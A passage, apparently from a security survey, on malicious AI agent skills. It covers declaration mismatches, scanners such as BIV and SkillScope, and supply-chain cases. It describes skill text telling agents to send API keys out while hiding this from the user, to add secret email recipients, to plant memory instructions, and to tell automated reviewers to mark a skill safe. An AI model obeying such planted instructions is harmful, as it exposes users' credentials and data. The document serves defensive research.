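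The agent's software would have to track which skill prompted each action, reduce the child's access for the duration of the call, and apply the same limit to any program the child started. Attributing actions to skills would be difficult in Claude Code because a skill's text stays in the conversation after the agent moves on to other work. Bhardwaj assigns the comparison between parent and child to the runtime sandbox, which is still only a design.

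## Use of undeclared resources

A skill exceeds its declaration if it uses a resource that its author left out, even if it doesn't steal data or gain administrator rights. Honest authors also leave resources out, so finding an omission is easier than determining whether it is malicious.

### Under-declaration and over-declaration

Let *A* be the set of capabilities a skill actually has and *D* the set its author declared. Under-declaration is *A* ∖ *D*, the capabilities the skill has but its author did not declare. Over-declaration is *D* ∖ *A*, the capabilities its author declared but the skill does not have. WRITE access includes READ access, so it counts as both capabilities when computing these differences.

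Suppose a variant of the invoice skill saves its totals in a spreadsheet and uses an API key from the environment to look up exchange rates. Its author declares READ access to the filesystem but forgets to declare the API key. The declaration also includes WRITE access to the network, which an earlier version needed, and READ access to the clipboard, which the author copied from a template.

| Resource | Declared | Actual | Difference |
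|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | READ | WRITE | WRITE under-declared |
| Environment | NONE | READ | READ under-declared |
| Network | WRITE | READ | WRITE over-declared |
| Clipboard | READ | NONE | READ over-declared |

The two differences are therefore

*A* ∖ *D* = { (filesystem, WRITE), (environment, READ) }

*D* ∖ *A* = { (network, WRITE), (clipboard, READ) }.

Only under-declaration breaks confinement, and SkillFortify's violation check tests only for that. Over-declaration still matters because a user who accepts the declaration accepts access the skill doesn't need.

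An analyser has to work with the inferred capabilities *I* instead of *A*. If its analysis is sound, *I* contains everything in *A*, and so

*A* ∖ *D* ⊆ *I* ∖ *D* and *D* ∖ *I* ⊆ *D* ∖ *A*.

A sound analyser therefore reports every under-declaration, but may also report some false ones. Every over-declaration it reports is real, but it may miss others. An analyser that overlooks operations loses both guarantees. If it overlooked the script's web request, for example, it would wrongly report that the skill never uses the network.

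Static comparison of a skill's access with its declaration suits undeclared use better than exfiltration or privilege escalation, because undeclared use depends only on those two things. To recognise exfiltration, an analyst must know where data go and who should receive them. Escalation can depend on the user's account or on what happens after the task ends. But the comparison requires a declaration that an analyser can use, in a vocabulary that includes a term for the resource. Most published skills lack a usable declaration, and the standard's own field has no term for some of the most sensitive resources.

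### What authors declare

Some older formats for extending language models required more detailed declarations. Li and colleagues note that a ChatGPT plugin came with a machine-readable list of its operations and their parameters. The nearest equivalent for agent skills is the allowed-tools field, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings that Pandey and colleagues could parse used it. Static comparison is impossible for the other 87% because they lack this field.

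Pandey and colleagues checked the 770 lists against the capabilities that an AI model had inferred from each skill's files.

| Result | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated some access and overstated other access | 157 | 20% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

59% of the lists understated what the skill could do, and 39% overstated it. Skill authors mostly left out shell and network access, and mostly overstated file reading. Pandey and colleagues suggest that authors readily name concrete abilities such as reading a file, but overlook diffuse ones such as running commands.

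The comparison covered only five kinds of access, because the field has no term for credentials or environment variables. An author can mention them in the free-text compatibility note, but an analyser cannot reliably match prose against code. The 59% therefore excludes undeclared access to credentials and environment variables, which is among the omissions a reviewer would most want to know about. Across the whole sample, 13% of listings contained evidence of access to credentials.

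Authors on ClawHub declared the resources their skills use in 17.7% of listings, compared with 9.9% on skillsmp, the other marketplace in the study. But 88% of the declarations on ClawHub understated the skill's access, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

Calling these lists "understated" is slightly unfair. Because the field only pre-approves tools, an author might deliberately leave out the shell so that the agent keeps asking before it runs a command. Overstatement is arguably more harmful in practice, since it removes prompts for tools that the skill doesn't need.

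The figures also come from a scanner that no outside party has evaluated. It was built by Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work. The sample deliberately excluded the most popular skills and those that nobody uses.

Developers have made four separate proposals to add fields for credentials, environment access or permissions to the standard. New fields would standardize the vocabulary, but skill authors would still have to fill them in correctly. Having an AI agent fill them in may not help much. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents frequently omitted permissions that a task needed and included others that it didn't. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or independent assessor could instead derive a profile from the skill's files and sign it, though they have not built such a system.

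### Why Android apps asked for too much

Earlier studies of permissions found the opposite error. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. More than half of these apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 6% had more than four.

Android 2.2, the version the team studied, defined 134 permissions. Each app had to declare the ones it needed, and the phone showed them to the user at installation. The team's tool, Stowaway, identified the system functions an app called and the permissions those calls required, then compared those permissions with the ones the app declared. Because Android's documentation was too incomplete to show which permissions each function required, the team modified Android to record its permission checks while automated tests called 85% of the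 available functions.

Android enforced apps' declarations by refusing any call to a protected function from an app without the right permission. Even code that bypassed Android's programming interface could not open a network connection without permission, because the underlying Linux system checked that too. Apart from flaws in this enforcement, an app could use only what it had declared, so *A* ∖ *D* was empty and the only possible error was declaring more than the app used.

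Developers had little help avoiding that error. The documentation gave permission requirements for 78 functions, while Felt and colleagues found requirements for 1,259. A developer whose app failed because it lacked a permission might add permissions until it worked, and would not notice if some were unnecessary. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were mostly trying to request only what they needed.

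Unlike Android developers, skill authors have little incentive to declare every resource they use. A skill whose author forgets to declare network access works just as well, perhaps with an extra prompt, so the author never discovers the mistake. Pandey and colleagues also attribute the difference to the lack of enforcement. If agents began to enforce declarations, skill authors would probably start to over-declare, as Android developers did.

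### Behavioral Integrity Verification

An analyser can compensate for the missing field by treating a skill's description as part of its declaration. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), a paper from Palo Alto Networks, takes this approach. Its tool, BIV, uses a vocabulary of 29 capabilities in seven categories.

| Category | Capabilities | Examples |
|---|---|---|
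| Network | 4 | sending web requests, accepting connections |
| Filesystem | 7 | reading project files, reading sensitive files, deleting |
| Process execution | 4 | running shell commands, evaluating text as code |
| Environment | 3 | reading one variable, reading all of them |
| Encoding | 3 | encryption, compression |
| Credentials | 3 | reading, creating or transmitting them |
| Instructions to the model | 5 | overriding other instructions, concealing actions |

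Unlike Bhardwaj's eight resource types, this vocabulary distinguishes a skill that reads project files from one that reads private keys. It also includes techniques that are not resources, such as compression. But it has no separate terms for databases, the clipboard, the browser or calls to other skills, all of which Bhardwaj includes.

BIV finds a skill's declared capabilities by parsing the labelled fields in its files and using a language model to read the descriptions. It infers what the skill can do by tracing data through Python code, including between functions, and using a language model to read the instructions. In shell scripts, JavaScript and TypeScript, it only searches for text patterns, one file at a time. A model must quote a supporting passage for each capability it reports, and BIV discards the claim if the passage isn't in the skill's files. Wu, Li and Liu call the inferred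 capabilities the skill's actual behaviour, but BIV never runs the skill.

Applying BIV to 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry revealed 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187 (54%) were under-declarations and the rest were over-declarations. Similar mismatches were grouped automatically. At least one mismatch that fitted into a group appeared in 80.0% of skills, and 91.0% had at least one mismatch of any kind.

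These figures are estimates. Two people checked whether the recorded evidence supported the claimed capability in 150 cases, and at least one of them could not decide in 28. Of the other 122 claims, between 87.7% and 97.5% were supported, depending on how one counts disagreements about which capability was involved. In a separate check, two language models not used in the extraction upheld only 61.1% of capability claims on average. The evidence is weakest for 72,042 over-declarations in skills that contain no code, because identifying both the declared capability and its absence depends on interpreting prose.

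### Mismatches and malice

Wu, Li and Liu next tried to separate careless authors from malicious ones. Fifteen fixed rules classified 45.9% of the grouped mismatches, and a language model classified the rest using all of a skill's mismatches together. The two methods attributed 81.1% of mismatches to oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. The oversight figure includes 8,004 mismatches that the classifier labelled ambiguous. Without them, the split is 80.1% to 19.9%.

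A mismatch on its own is therefore weak evidence of malice. Wu, Li and Liu classed 8.8% of all the skills as malicious. Even if every one of those had a mismatch, the share of mismatched skills that were malicious would be only

8.8% / 80.0% = 11%.

A skill with a mismatch would then have an 11% probability of being malicious, compared with 8.8% for skills overall. A marketplace that rejected every mismatched skill would remove most of its catalogue, and about nine in ten of the rejected skills would not be malicious by the team's classification.

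The 18.9% figure covers both over-declaration and under-declaration, but only under-declaration is a violation in Bhardwaj's sense. The rules treat over-declaration as innocent by default. The grouped mismatches include 99,202 under-declarations. If all of the roughly 31,000 adversarial mismatches were under-declarations, they would make up about 31% of under-declarations.

The classifier may also label benign skills as malicious. One of its rules infers credential theft when a skill accesses a credential and makes an outgoing network connection. The benign invoice skill could match this rule because it sends its API key to the exchange-rate service that issued the key. BIV records that data go from a credential to the network, but not which server receives them. The human review covered only capabilities, so nobody checked the intent labels by hand.

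Some kinds of under-declaration are more suspicious than others. The classifier found adversarial intent in 10% of cases involving files, 12% involving running programs, 37% involving the network and 56% involving credentials. The figure was 96% for instructions to the model, but this is largely circular, because the first of the fifteen rules labels any such instruction as adversarial.

Mismatches are more useful when combined with other evidence. In one case, a skill for editing presentations declared only file access. A single line in one of its scripts decoded a hidden program that repeatedly connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the skill safe even when given BIV's findings. BIV overrode this verdict because the script decoded text and ran it as code, neither of which the skill's author had declared.

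Wu, Li and Liu tested this combination of findings, model and override on 44 real malicious skills. It detected 28, while the same model given only the files detected 14. Across their whole benchmark, which also included synthetic attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 11 out of 502 benign skills.

### Reading a skill and running it

Running a skill can show whether it uses the access that an analyser infers. Pandey and colleagues had an agent try out all but three of their 6,309 listings in a sandbox, which recorded the programs it started, the tools it called and its network traffic. Half the listings contained evidence of shell access, but the sandbox recorded shell commands for only 518, about one in twelve of those tried.

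The static analysis could be right despite the gap, because each listing normally ran once and one session uses only a few of the paths through a skill. Some listings included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings, but the agent never ran it because no other file in the skill mentioned it.

Runtime evidence is also imperfect because the agent itself uses resources. When the team ran the agent without the skill for a small group of listings, the agent used the shell and read environment variables every time, so these two kinds of access could not be attributed to the skill. With this caveat, 91 of the 770 listings with an allowed-tools list used at least one of the five comparable kinds of access in the sandbox, and 54 of those 91 used a kind that the list omitted.

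The two methods also tended to find different problems:

| Problem | Listings flagged from files | Listings flagged from running |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data crossing a trust boundary | 809 | 1,066 |
| Compromise spreading beyond one component | 526 | 730 |
| Agent's authority extending past the task | 776 | 182 |
| Unvetted third-party components | 703 | 1 |

A sandbox can record data as it moves, whereas the static findings about sensitive data mostly concern ways data could leave. Static analysis can also reveal a dependency that the skill never loads during a short test. At least one of the two methods found a risk in 3,339 listings, but both flagged only 978 of them.

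If a skill uses undeclared access in a sandbox, its declaration is wrong. The declaration may still be wrong if the sandbox run shows no such use, and only an analysis of the code that didn't run could settle the matter.

### Privilege relative to the task

A complete and accurate declaration can still permit more than a user wants. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill called deep-work, which is supposed to record periods of concentrated work and chart them. A user might ask to see the chart for the last seven days, but the skill's instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect and send details of the machine, its network settings and the user's command history. If the skill declared all this access, it would be confined, but drawing a chart would still not require that access.

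The SkillScope team compares a skill's actions with the user's request instead of the author's declaration. An action *a* is over-privileged for a request *p* if

*a* is not authorised by *p*, or *a* is unnecessary for *p*.

The definition applies only to consequential actions, such as reading sensitive data, sending data out, running commands or making lasting changes. The SkillScope tool tests whether an action is necessary by running the skill with and without it. The action is unnecessary if the run without it keeps the essential steps and still achieves what the user asked for. A language model judges this and also decides whether the request authorised the action.

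An action can be over-privileged for one request but not for another. If a user asks an invoice skill to convert dollar invoices into euros, the skill needs to contact an exchange-rate service. If all the invoices are already in euros, contacting that service is over-privileged, even though the skill's author declared network access.

No declaration written in advance can be exact for every request. Let *N*(*p*) be the access that request *p* needs. A declaration that lets the skill do its whole job must satisfy

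*N*(*p*) ⊑ *D* for every request *p* that the skill supports.

*D* must therefore cover the most demanding requests, which makes it too broad for most of the others. Splitting a skill into smaller ones or setting a separate limit for each request would reduce this excess.

SkillScope collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces. Its tool first picked out 8,328 with actions that seemed to go beyond the skill's stated purpose or to depend on the user's request. It then generated requests to trigger those actions and ran the skills, confirming over-privilege in 6,590 (9.6% of the total). The excess came at least partly from the skill's written instructions in 5,541 of these, and at least partly from its code in 1,498. Slightly more skills performed unneeded operations (55%) than collected or sent unneeded data (45%).

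Human reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and agreed with the tool in about 94% of cases, with the sample weighted to match the full set. In a separate test on 200 labelled skills, the tool found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. But it tests only requests that a language model generates from the skill's own files, and it has trouble with skills that need specialised data or a login to an outside service.

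The 9.6% doesn't contradict BIV's 80.0%, because a skill can fail either test and pass the other. A skill with a poor description has a mismatch but may do nothing unnecessary. The deep-work skill would have no mismatch if its author had described everything it does. SkillScope's measure is closer to what users care about, but it needs a user's request for comparison, which an analyser doesn't have when the user installs the skill.

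### Resources missing from the model

Bhardwaj's confinement theorem covers only the eight resource types in the profile. If a skill uses any other type of resource, the theorem does not limit that use, and the skill's author has no way to declare the resource.

One such resource is processor time, which cryptocurrency mining uses to earn money for the attacker while the user pays for the electricity and has a slower machine. Bhardwaj included 12 mining skills in the benchmark, and SkillFortify flagged all of them. Like the tool's other detections, these came from its pattern catalogue, not the confinement theorem. With only 12 examples, the catalogue's true detection rate for similar skills could be as low as about 76%.

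A mining skill usually has to start a program and contact a server, so the violation check might catch it if its author declared neither kind of access. If the author declared both, the skill could run the processor at full load for days and remain confined.

BIV's longer vocabulary has the same gap. Its 29 capabilities do not include mining or other misuse of computing power, although its labels for an author's intent do. Wu, Li and Liu acknowledge that their counts cannot include capabilities outside the vocabulary.

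Bhardwaj's list also omits an agent's memory, so a change to memory appears at most as WRITE access to the filesystem. Memory would be fairly easy to add as a ninth type, because no access, read access and write access all make sense for it. Bhardwaj's proofs would still hold with nine types, though the analyser would need new rules to recognise memory access.

Processor time is harder to add. Every program uses some, so the amount matters, and the four access levels cannot express amounts. The same is true of paid API quota, the number of requests a user's account can make to a service that charges for them. Suppose the exchange-rate service charges one cent per request, and a user has 1,000 invoices in three currencies. A script that remembers each rate makes three requests and costs three cents, while one that looks up the rate for every invoice costs $10.

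SkillFortify infers the same profile for both scripts because it counts the operations in a loop only once. This is valid for access levels, but it ignores the number of repetitions, which determines the cost. Even a more detailed static analysis could not give the exact cost in advance, because that depends on how many invoices the user has. A program that counts requests as the skill makes them could stop the skill at a limit.

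## Instructions addressed to the model

Some skills contain no scripts, only prose in a SKILL.md file, and the effect of that prose depends on the model that reads it. An analyser that infers capabilities from code can therefore determine little about what these skills can do.

### Two halves of a skill

Metere divides a running skill into two sides. One side is the scripts, which are programs in known languages. An analyser can read the text of a program *p* and estimate *E*(*p*), the set of effects that *p* could have on any input. The other side is the agent's language model. It reads the skill's prose along with the agent's system prompt (standing instructions from the product's developer), the user's messages and the output of any tools it has used. It then calls a tool, writes to the user or ends its turn.

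An analyser can examine a skill's written instructions but not the rest of the model's input, and it may not know which model will run the skill. If SKILL.md asks the agent to "clean up afterwards", one model might delete a temporary file and another might delete invoices.

An analyser can't work out how a model will respond to a skill's instructions from the prose alone. This seems to be the main difficulty, and it would remain even if the model always chose its most likely next word, which would make it predictable in principle. Metere instead attributes the difference between scripts and models to randomness, because a script follows fixed rules while a model samples its output.

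A sound analyser would have to assume that prose instructions, like an unexamined program, could lead to anything the session permits, because some model in some conversation might respond to a sentence by using any of its tools. SkillFortify can underestimate what a skill does, because it infers nothing from prose unless the prose contains an item that one of its rules recognises, such as a web address. Bhardwaj promises only that a skill cannot exceed its declaration "within the modelled domain". That domain doesn't include how a model reasons about text, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks that arise from the model's reasoning.

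Metere relies on a form of runtime enforcement that checks each tool call before it takes effect, and doesn't try to analyse the model either.

### The three threats without a script

Suppose the invoice skill has no script. Its SKILL.md contains instructions for the agent to read the user's invoices, convert the amounts and write a summary. The agent can already open files, send email and save notes to its memory. A malicious author could carry out each of the three attacks by adding a sentence or two of ordinary English to SKILL.md.

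| Threat | What the added prose asks for | What the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | a copy of each summary for an extra recipient | the user's email account |
| Privilege escalation | a lasting note that this skill's requests need no confirmation | the agent's memory |
| Use of undeclared resources | a search of the user's other documents for customer details | the agent's file tools |

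These requests can be written without a command, web address, environment variable or code block. If the prose also contains none of the keywords that SkillFortify matches, the inferred level is NONE for every resource. That inferred profile is within any declaration, so the skill passes even if its author declares no access. The skill would still be able to read files and send data over the network.

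The inferred profile won't always be empty, because a web address in the prose triggers the network rule whether or not the agent is meant to visit it.

### The standing of a skill's text

Agents have a reason to follow such requests because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the software running them typically inserts the text of SKILL.md as a message from the user, sometimes with a system prompt to follow the skill's instructions carefully. This gives a stranger's text the same authority as the user's own request. Chen and colleagues call this "trust elevation" and identify it as a confused deputy problem that static analysis cannot solve.

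Malicious skills are harder for an agent to resist than malicious web pages. An agent can reasonably ignore an instruction it finds in a web page, because the user only asked it to read the page. But a user who installs a skill wants the agent to follow the skill's instructions.

Chen and colleagues suggest labelling skill text with its level of trust and running skills with reduced privileges. A label would help if a skill's instructions openly contradicted the user's, but it would help less with the extra email recipient, since the user probably never said who should receive the summary. The agent would have to judge whether each instruction served the user's purpose.

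Chen and colleagues claim that even a well-intentioned agent cannot tell a skill's instructions from the user's intent, but their own experiment suggests that this is too strong. They had two models run malicious skills in a sandbox containing decoy credentials and recorded whether each model mentioned a threat and whether the credentials leaked.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
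| Mentioned a threat, attacks carried in code | 69.3% | 29.6% |
| Leaked the decoy credentials, all runs | 1 of 150 | 12 of 236 |

Claude refused outright in only about 11% of runs, but it usually did not send the credentials. The comparison with Gemini is rough because the models did not run identical sets of skills, and a model could count as having noticed a threat merely by using a word such as "credential". Most of the attacks were in code, though two of Gemini's leaks came from prompt injection. Both models have since been superseded. Still, the results fit Metere's view that a skill's effect depends partly on the model that runs it.

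### Attacks in code and attacks in prose

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, measured how often real attackers use each half of a skill. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the community marketplaces skills.rest and skillsmp. They searched the files for suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to read the instructions, because malicious prose varies too much for fixed patterns to catch. These checks left 4,287 candidates.

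The team ran every candidate in an isolated container with fake API and SSH keys, and monitored its files, system calls and network traffic. Of the candidates, 762 showed at least one warning sign, such as sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed that 157 of them, or 0.16% of the original collection, were malicious. The marketplaces later removed all 157.

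The team sorted the confirmed skills by two attack techniques: downloading and running outside code, and instruction override, in which text in the skill is meant to displace the user's instructions or the agent's safety rules.

| Technique | Skills |
|---|---|
| Outside code only | 110 |
| Instruction override only | 16 |
| Both | 8 |
| Neither | 23 |

Attacks through code thus seem far more common, but one publisher accounts for much of the difference. It produced 85 of the 157 skills from a single template, each posing as a tool for a different brand, and at least 83 of them used outside code. Without this publisher, at most 35 skills using outside code would remain, compared with at least 14 that relied on instruction override alone.

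The confirmation method is probably also better at detecting malicious code than malicious instructions. Stolen keys and unexpected connections show up in a sandbox, but a skill that makes the agent give bad advice might show no warning sign. The 157 confirmed skills are therefore a minimum. When the team re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated within the 60-second limit, although a dormant trigger is not necessarily malicious.

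Liu and colleagues also counted 632 flaws in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. They conclude that analysing code misses most of the problem, but that doesn't quite follow, because SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose. Only 209 of the flaws involved manipulating the agent through instructions or leaking its context, so at least 323 of the 532 flaws in SKILL.md were of other kinds, such as commands to download and run a program. An analyser that reads commands in SKILL.md, as SkillFortify does, could detect some of these.

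Such an analyser would miss some of the skills that relied on instructions. One email skill instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without asking or telling the user. The only destination was an email address, for which SkillFortify has no rule. A skill for the messaging service Slack prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions, which removed a chance for the user to object and required no access to any resource.

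### Instructions hidden from human reviewers

Some skill authors hide malicious instructions because a person who reads SKILL.md before installing a skill might notice, for example, a request to copy every email to a stranger. In October 2026, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* reported on 35,878 skills submitted to its service and classed 6,637 as malicious. Of these, 62% contained no malicious code and relied on plain-language instructions.

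This is a much larger share than Liu and colleagues found, but the two samples are hard to compare because VirusTotal's classification did not depend on observing malicious behavior in a sandbox, and people and companies chose which skills to submit. That selection also means the 6,637 do not show how common malicious skills are in marketplaces.

VirusTotal found hidden instructions in 90 of the malicious skills, or 1.4%.

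| Where the instruction was | Skills |
|---|---|
| Below a long run of blank lines | 56 |
| In a comment that web pages and previews don't display | 28 |
| In invisible characters, or in text broken up by them | 6 |

These are minimum figures, because VirusTotal counted a skill only if the hidden text included the instruction it had flagged as malicious. However, some of the six skills with invisible characters were demonstrations with harmless or placeholder instructions.

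In most of the other malicious skills, the harmful text was in plain view, but a reviewer could still approve it because an instruction to send data somewhere "for validation" can look routine. Four skills named api-helper each contained a comment instructing the agent to send all available API keys to an outside address and not to mention the address to the user. The comment described sending the keys as standard security practice.

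One skill was presented as a read-only check for hidden text in an agent's memory files. The skill itself contained hidden text directing the agent to save a permanent instruction to end every response with an advertisement for the attacker. The advertisement is a minor nuisance, but the same method could store something more harmful. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, including one that put attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory.

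Another of VirusTotal's example skills retrieves statistics from the World Health Organization. A hidden final line instructs the agent to report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria, whatever the data show. Limits on access don't address this harm or that of money-radar's biased advice.

Software may still detect text that is hidden from people. An analyser that reads the raw file also reads comments and anything below the blank lines, so SkillFortify's rules should extract the web address in api-helper. Invisible characters are harder to handle because they can split a phrase that a scanner is looking for. VirusTotal recommends removing these characters and collapsing blank lines before scanning, and advises human reviewers to read the raw file to the end. These simple checks would expose most of the hidden text, but the reviewer would still have to judge what it means.

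### Review by a language model

A language model can interpret the meaning of a skill's prose, which fixed rules cannot do. VirusTotal (2026) describes such a review using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model reads SKILL.md and then any scripts or other resources it mentions. It summarises what the skill does rather than what its author claims, including whether the skill's instructions could push the agent into unsafe behaviour.

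Such a model-based review can also take the skill's purpose into account, since a password-testing command is normal in a tool for security professionals but not in a recipe organiser. When Chen and colleagues used SkillsMetric to score 138,133 real skills, the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, which need the same dangerous-looking commands as malware. In scanner comparisons, adding a model has raised both detection rates and false alarms.

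The main drawback of model review is that it is slow. SkillsMetric processed 142 skills per second, reading only their SKILL.md files, while Chen and colleagues put model review at about one skill per second. At those speeds, scanning their whole collection would take 16 minutes with fixed rules and 38 hours with a model. They propose using a model only for the roughly 2% of skills that static analysis cannot classify confidently, which would cut model review time about fiftyfold.

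This saving could cause the review to miss the attacks it is meant to catch. A share of 2% is close to the 1.75% of skills that scored above SkillsMetric's usual threshold, and at that threshold the tool had missed most prompt injection attacks. Attacks written purely in prose give static analysis the least to detect, so they are the most likely to be filtered out before the review that could recognise them. A marketplace would do better to have a model review every skill. Thirty-eight hours is not prohibitive for an entire catalogue, and running several copies of the model in parallel could shorten it.

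More seriously, the reviewing model also reads text written by the attacker. Bhardwaj notes that models used as judges are susceptible to adversarial input. The supposed memory checker in VirusTotal's collection ended with a paragraph addressed to automated reviewers, containing a claim that the skill had passed an audit and an instruction to mark it as safe.

Marketplaces can reduce this risk by combining several kinds of evidence. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues released data on 67,453 OpenClaw skills, with the marketplace's final verdict on each and findings from VirusTotal, a set of static rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. But combining scanners helps only if they fail on different skills. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that its first attempt got an overtly malicious skill past both model-based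 scanners it tested.

A model that reviews a skill has some advantages over the agent that uses it. The reviewer needs no access to the user's files or accounts, so misleading it produces a wrong verdict rather than an immediate theft. The attacker must also write text that seems harmless to the reviewer but still directs the agent, and an obvious appeal to reviewers is itself evidence of malice. Model review is therefore a useful filter, but it cannot complete a confinement guarantee, because even a reviewer that nobody could mislead would only be predicting how another model will respond to the skill's instructions in future conversations.

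## Later changes to a skill, and several skills acting together

Even an analysis that missed nothing would cover only the files as they were when it was run. Relying on its result later assumes that the agent runs the same files the analyser checked, and that judging each skill alone is enough. But a skill's author can update it at any time after publication, and an agent often has several skills installed at once.

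### The gap between check and use

Suppose an analyser checks a skill's files, *F*₀, on Monday and establishes that *I*(*F*₀) ⊑ *D*. The agent runs the skill on Friday, when its files are *F*₁. Monday's result guarantees that *I*(*F*₁) ⊑ *D* only if the files are the same; otherwise, someone has to check them again. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a harmless skill, waiting for it to pass review and gain users, and then making it malicious.

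An attacker may be able to change what a skill does without changing its files. In June 2026 the security company AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to design web pages with Google's Stitch tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill directed the agent to installation instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the address led to the real Stitch documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR got the skill into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars (endorsements from GitHub users) and advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the web page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script.

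The script sent AIR only the user's email address, and AIR counted roughly 26,000 agents from these messages. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the number, and AIR sells protection against this kind of attack. Its main product is a firewall that evaluates skills and plugins, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026). In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR claims to have "seized control" of the agents. That overstates the demonstration, in which the script took only email addresses and could have done no more than each agent's own access allowed.

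The method is easier to verify than the number. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced AIR's original report, *The Story of Skills*, and found the skill's file still public three months later. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions, because new software often needs up-to-date installation steps. The only problem was who owned the website. Hoppe argues that the usual scanners could not have caught this. SkillFortify's violation check couldn't have either, because the profile it infers doesn't depend on what the link leads to, as with a fake prerequisite.

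Outside content can also turn harmful without the skill author's involvement. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found skills citing web addresses that their authors had probably meant only as examples. The domains were real and had begun to redirect some visitors to scams. AIR also reports the takeover of repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which by its own count affected 134,000 agents.

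### Skills that turned malicious

In July 2026 an attacker exploited the same delay by changing the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attacker copied the code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a look-alike name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which then appeared on the marketplace skills.sh.

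| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the repository |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, whose files match the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup document to the skills |
| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills, still on the marketplace's list of trending skills |
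| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub have removed them, within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

Anyone who checked the skills on 5 July would have found only Paperclip's legitimate files. After 11 July, the setup document contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places for credentials and sent what it found to the attacker. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and the agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only SKILL.md could have missed the attack even after the change.

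The same attacker published two packages containing similar malware on PyPI, the public index of Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. One campaign is weak evidence, but it suggests that skill marketplaces were much slower to catch a known kind of malware.

Zenity reports more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills but warns that these are not unique users. Some individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each. If people usually installed the whole family together, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and only some of those would have run the malware. Zenity also sells agent security, and on 6 August it launched a service that runs skills in a contained environment to detect malicious behaviour (Zenity, 2026). But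 unlike AIR's figure, Zenity's comes from the marketplace's public counters, so others could check it.

### A pinned version that nobody verified

The usual defence against such changes is to pin a version. Most skills are stored in Git, which identifies each saved version of a project by a hash, a short string calculated from its contents. A marketplace can review one version, record its hash and tell agents to install exactly that version. Many installations lack this protection. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plug-ins whose updates have neither a pinned version nor a hash, so a user who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

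Pinning also fails if the agent doesn't enforce it. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. It affected plugins, which are packages that can contain skills and other add-ons. The four agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make an agent install different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

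The attack needed no action from the user. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could turn malicious on a machine where it was already installed. AIR had reported the flaw in June. Trent gives the state of the fixes:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | fixed in version 2.1.179 |
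| Codex | fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | no fix in the agent when AIR published |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and directed users to its successor, Antigravity |

AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent installs the files that a pin refers to. This seems right, since a marketplace can record the correct hash, but only the agent can compare it with the files that arrived. When AIR says that "millions" of agents were affected, it means that they had the flaw, not that anyone attacked them.

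A similar vulnerability predates Plugin4Shell, which AIR also calls the first supply chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. *OpenClaw B-M3*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes how OpenClaw installed packages from ClawHub without enforcing any check that the files were the intended ones. OpenClaw's developers fixed this in version 2026.4.8, months before AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell.

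### What hashes and lockfiles cover

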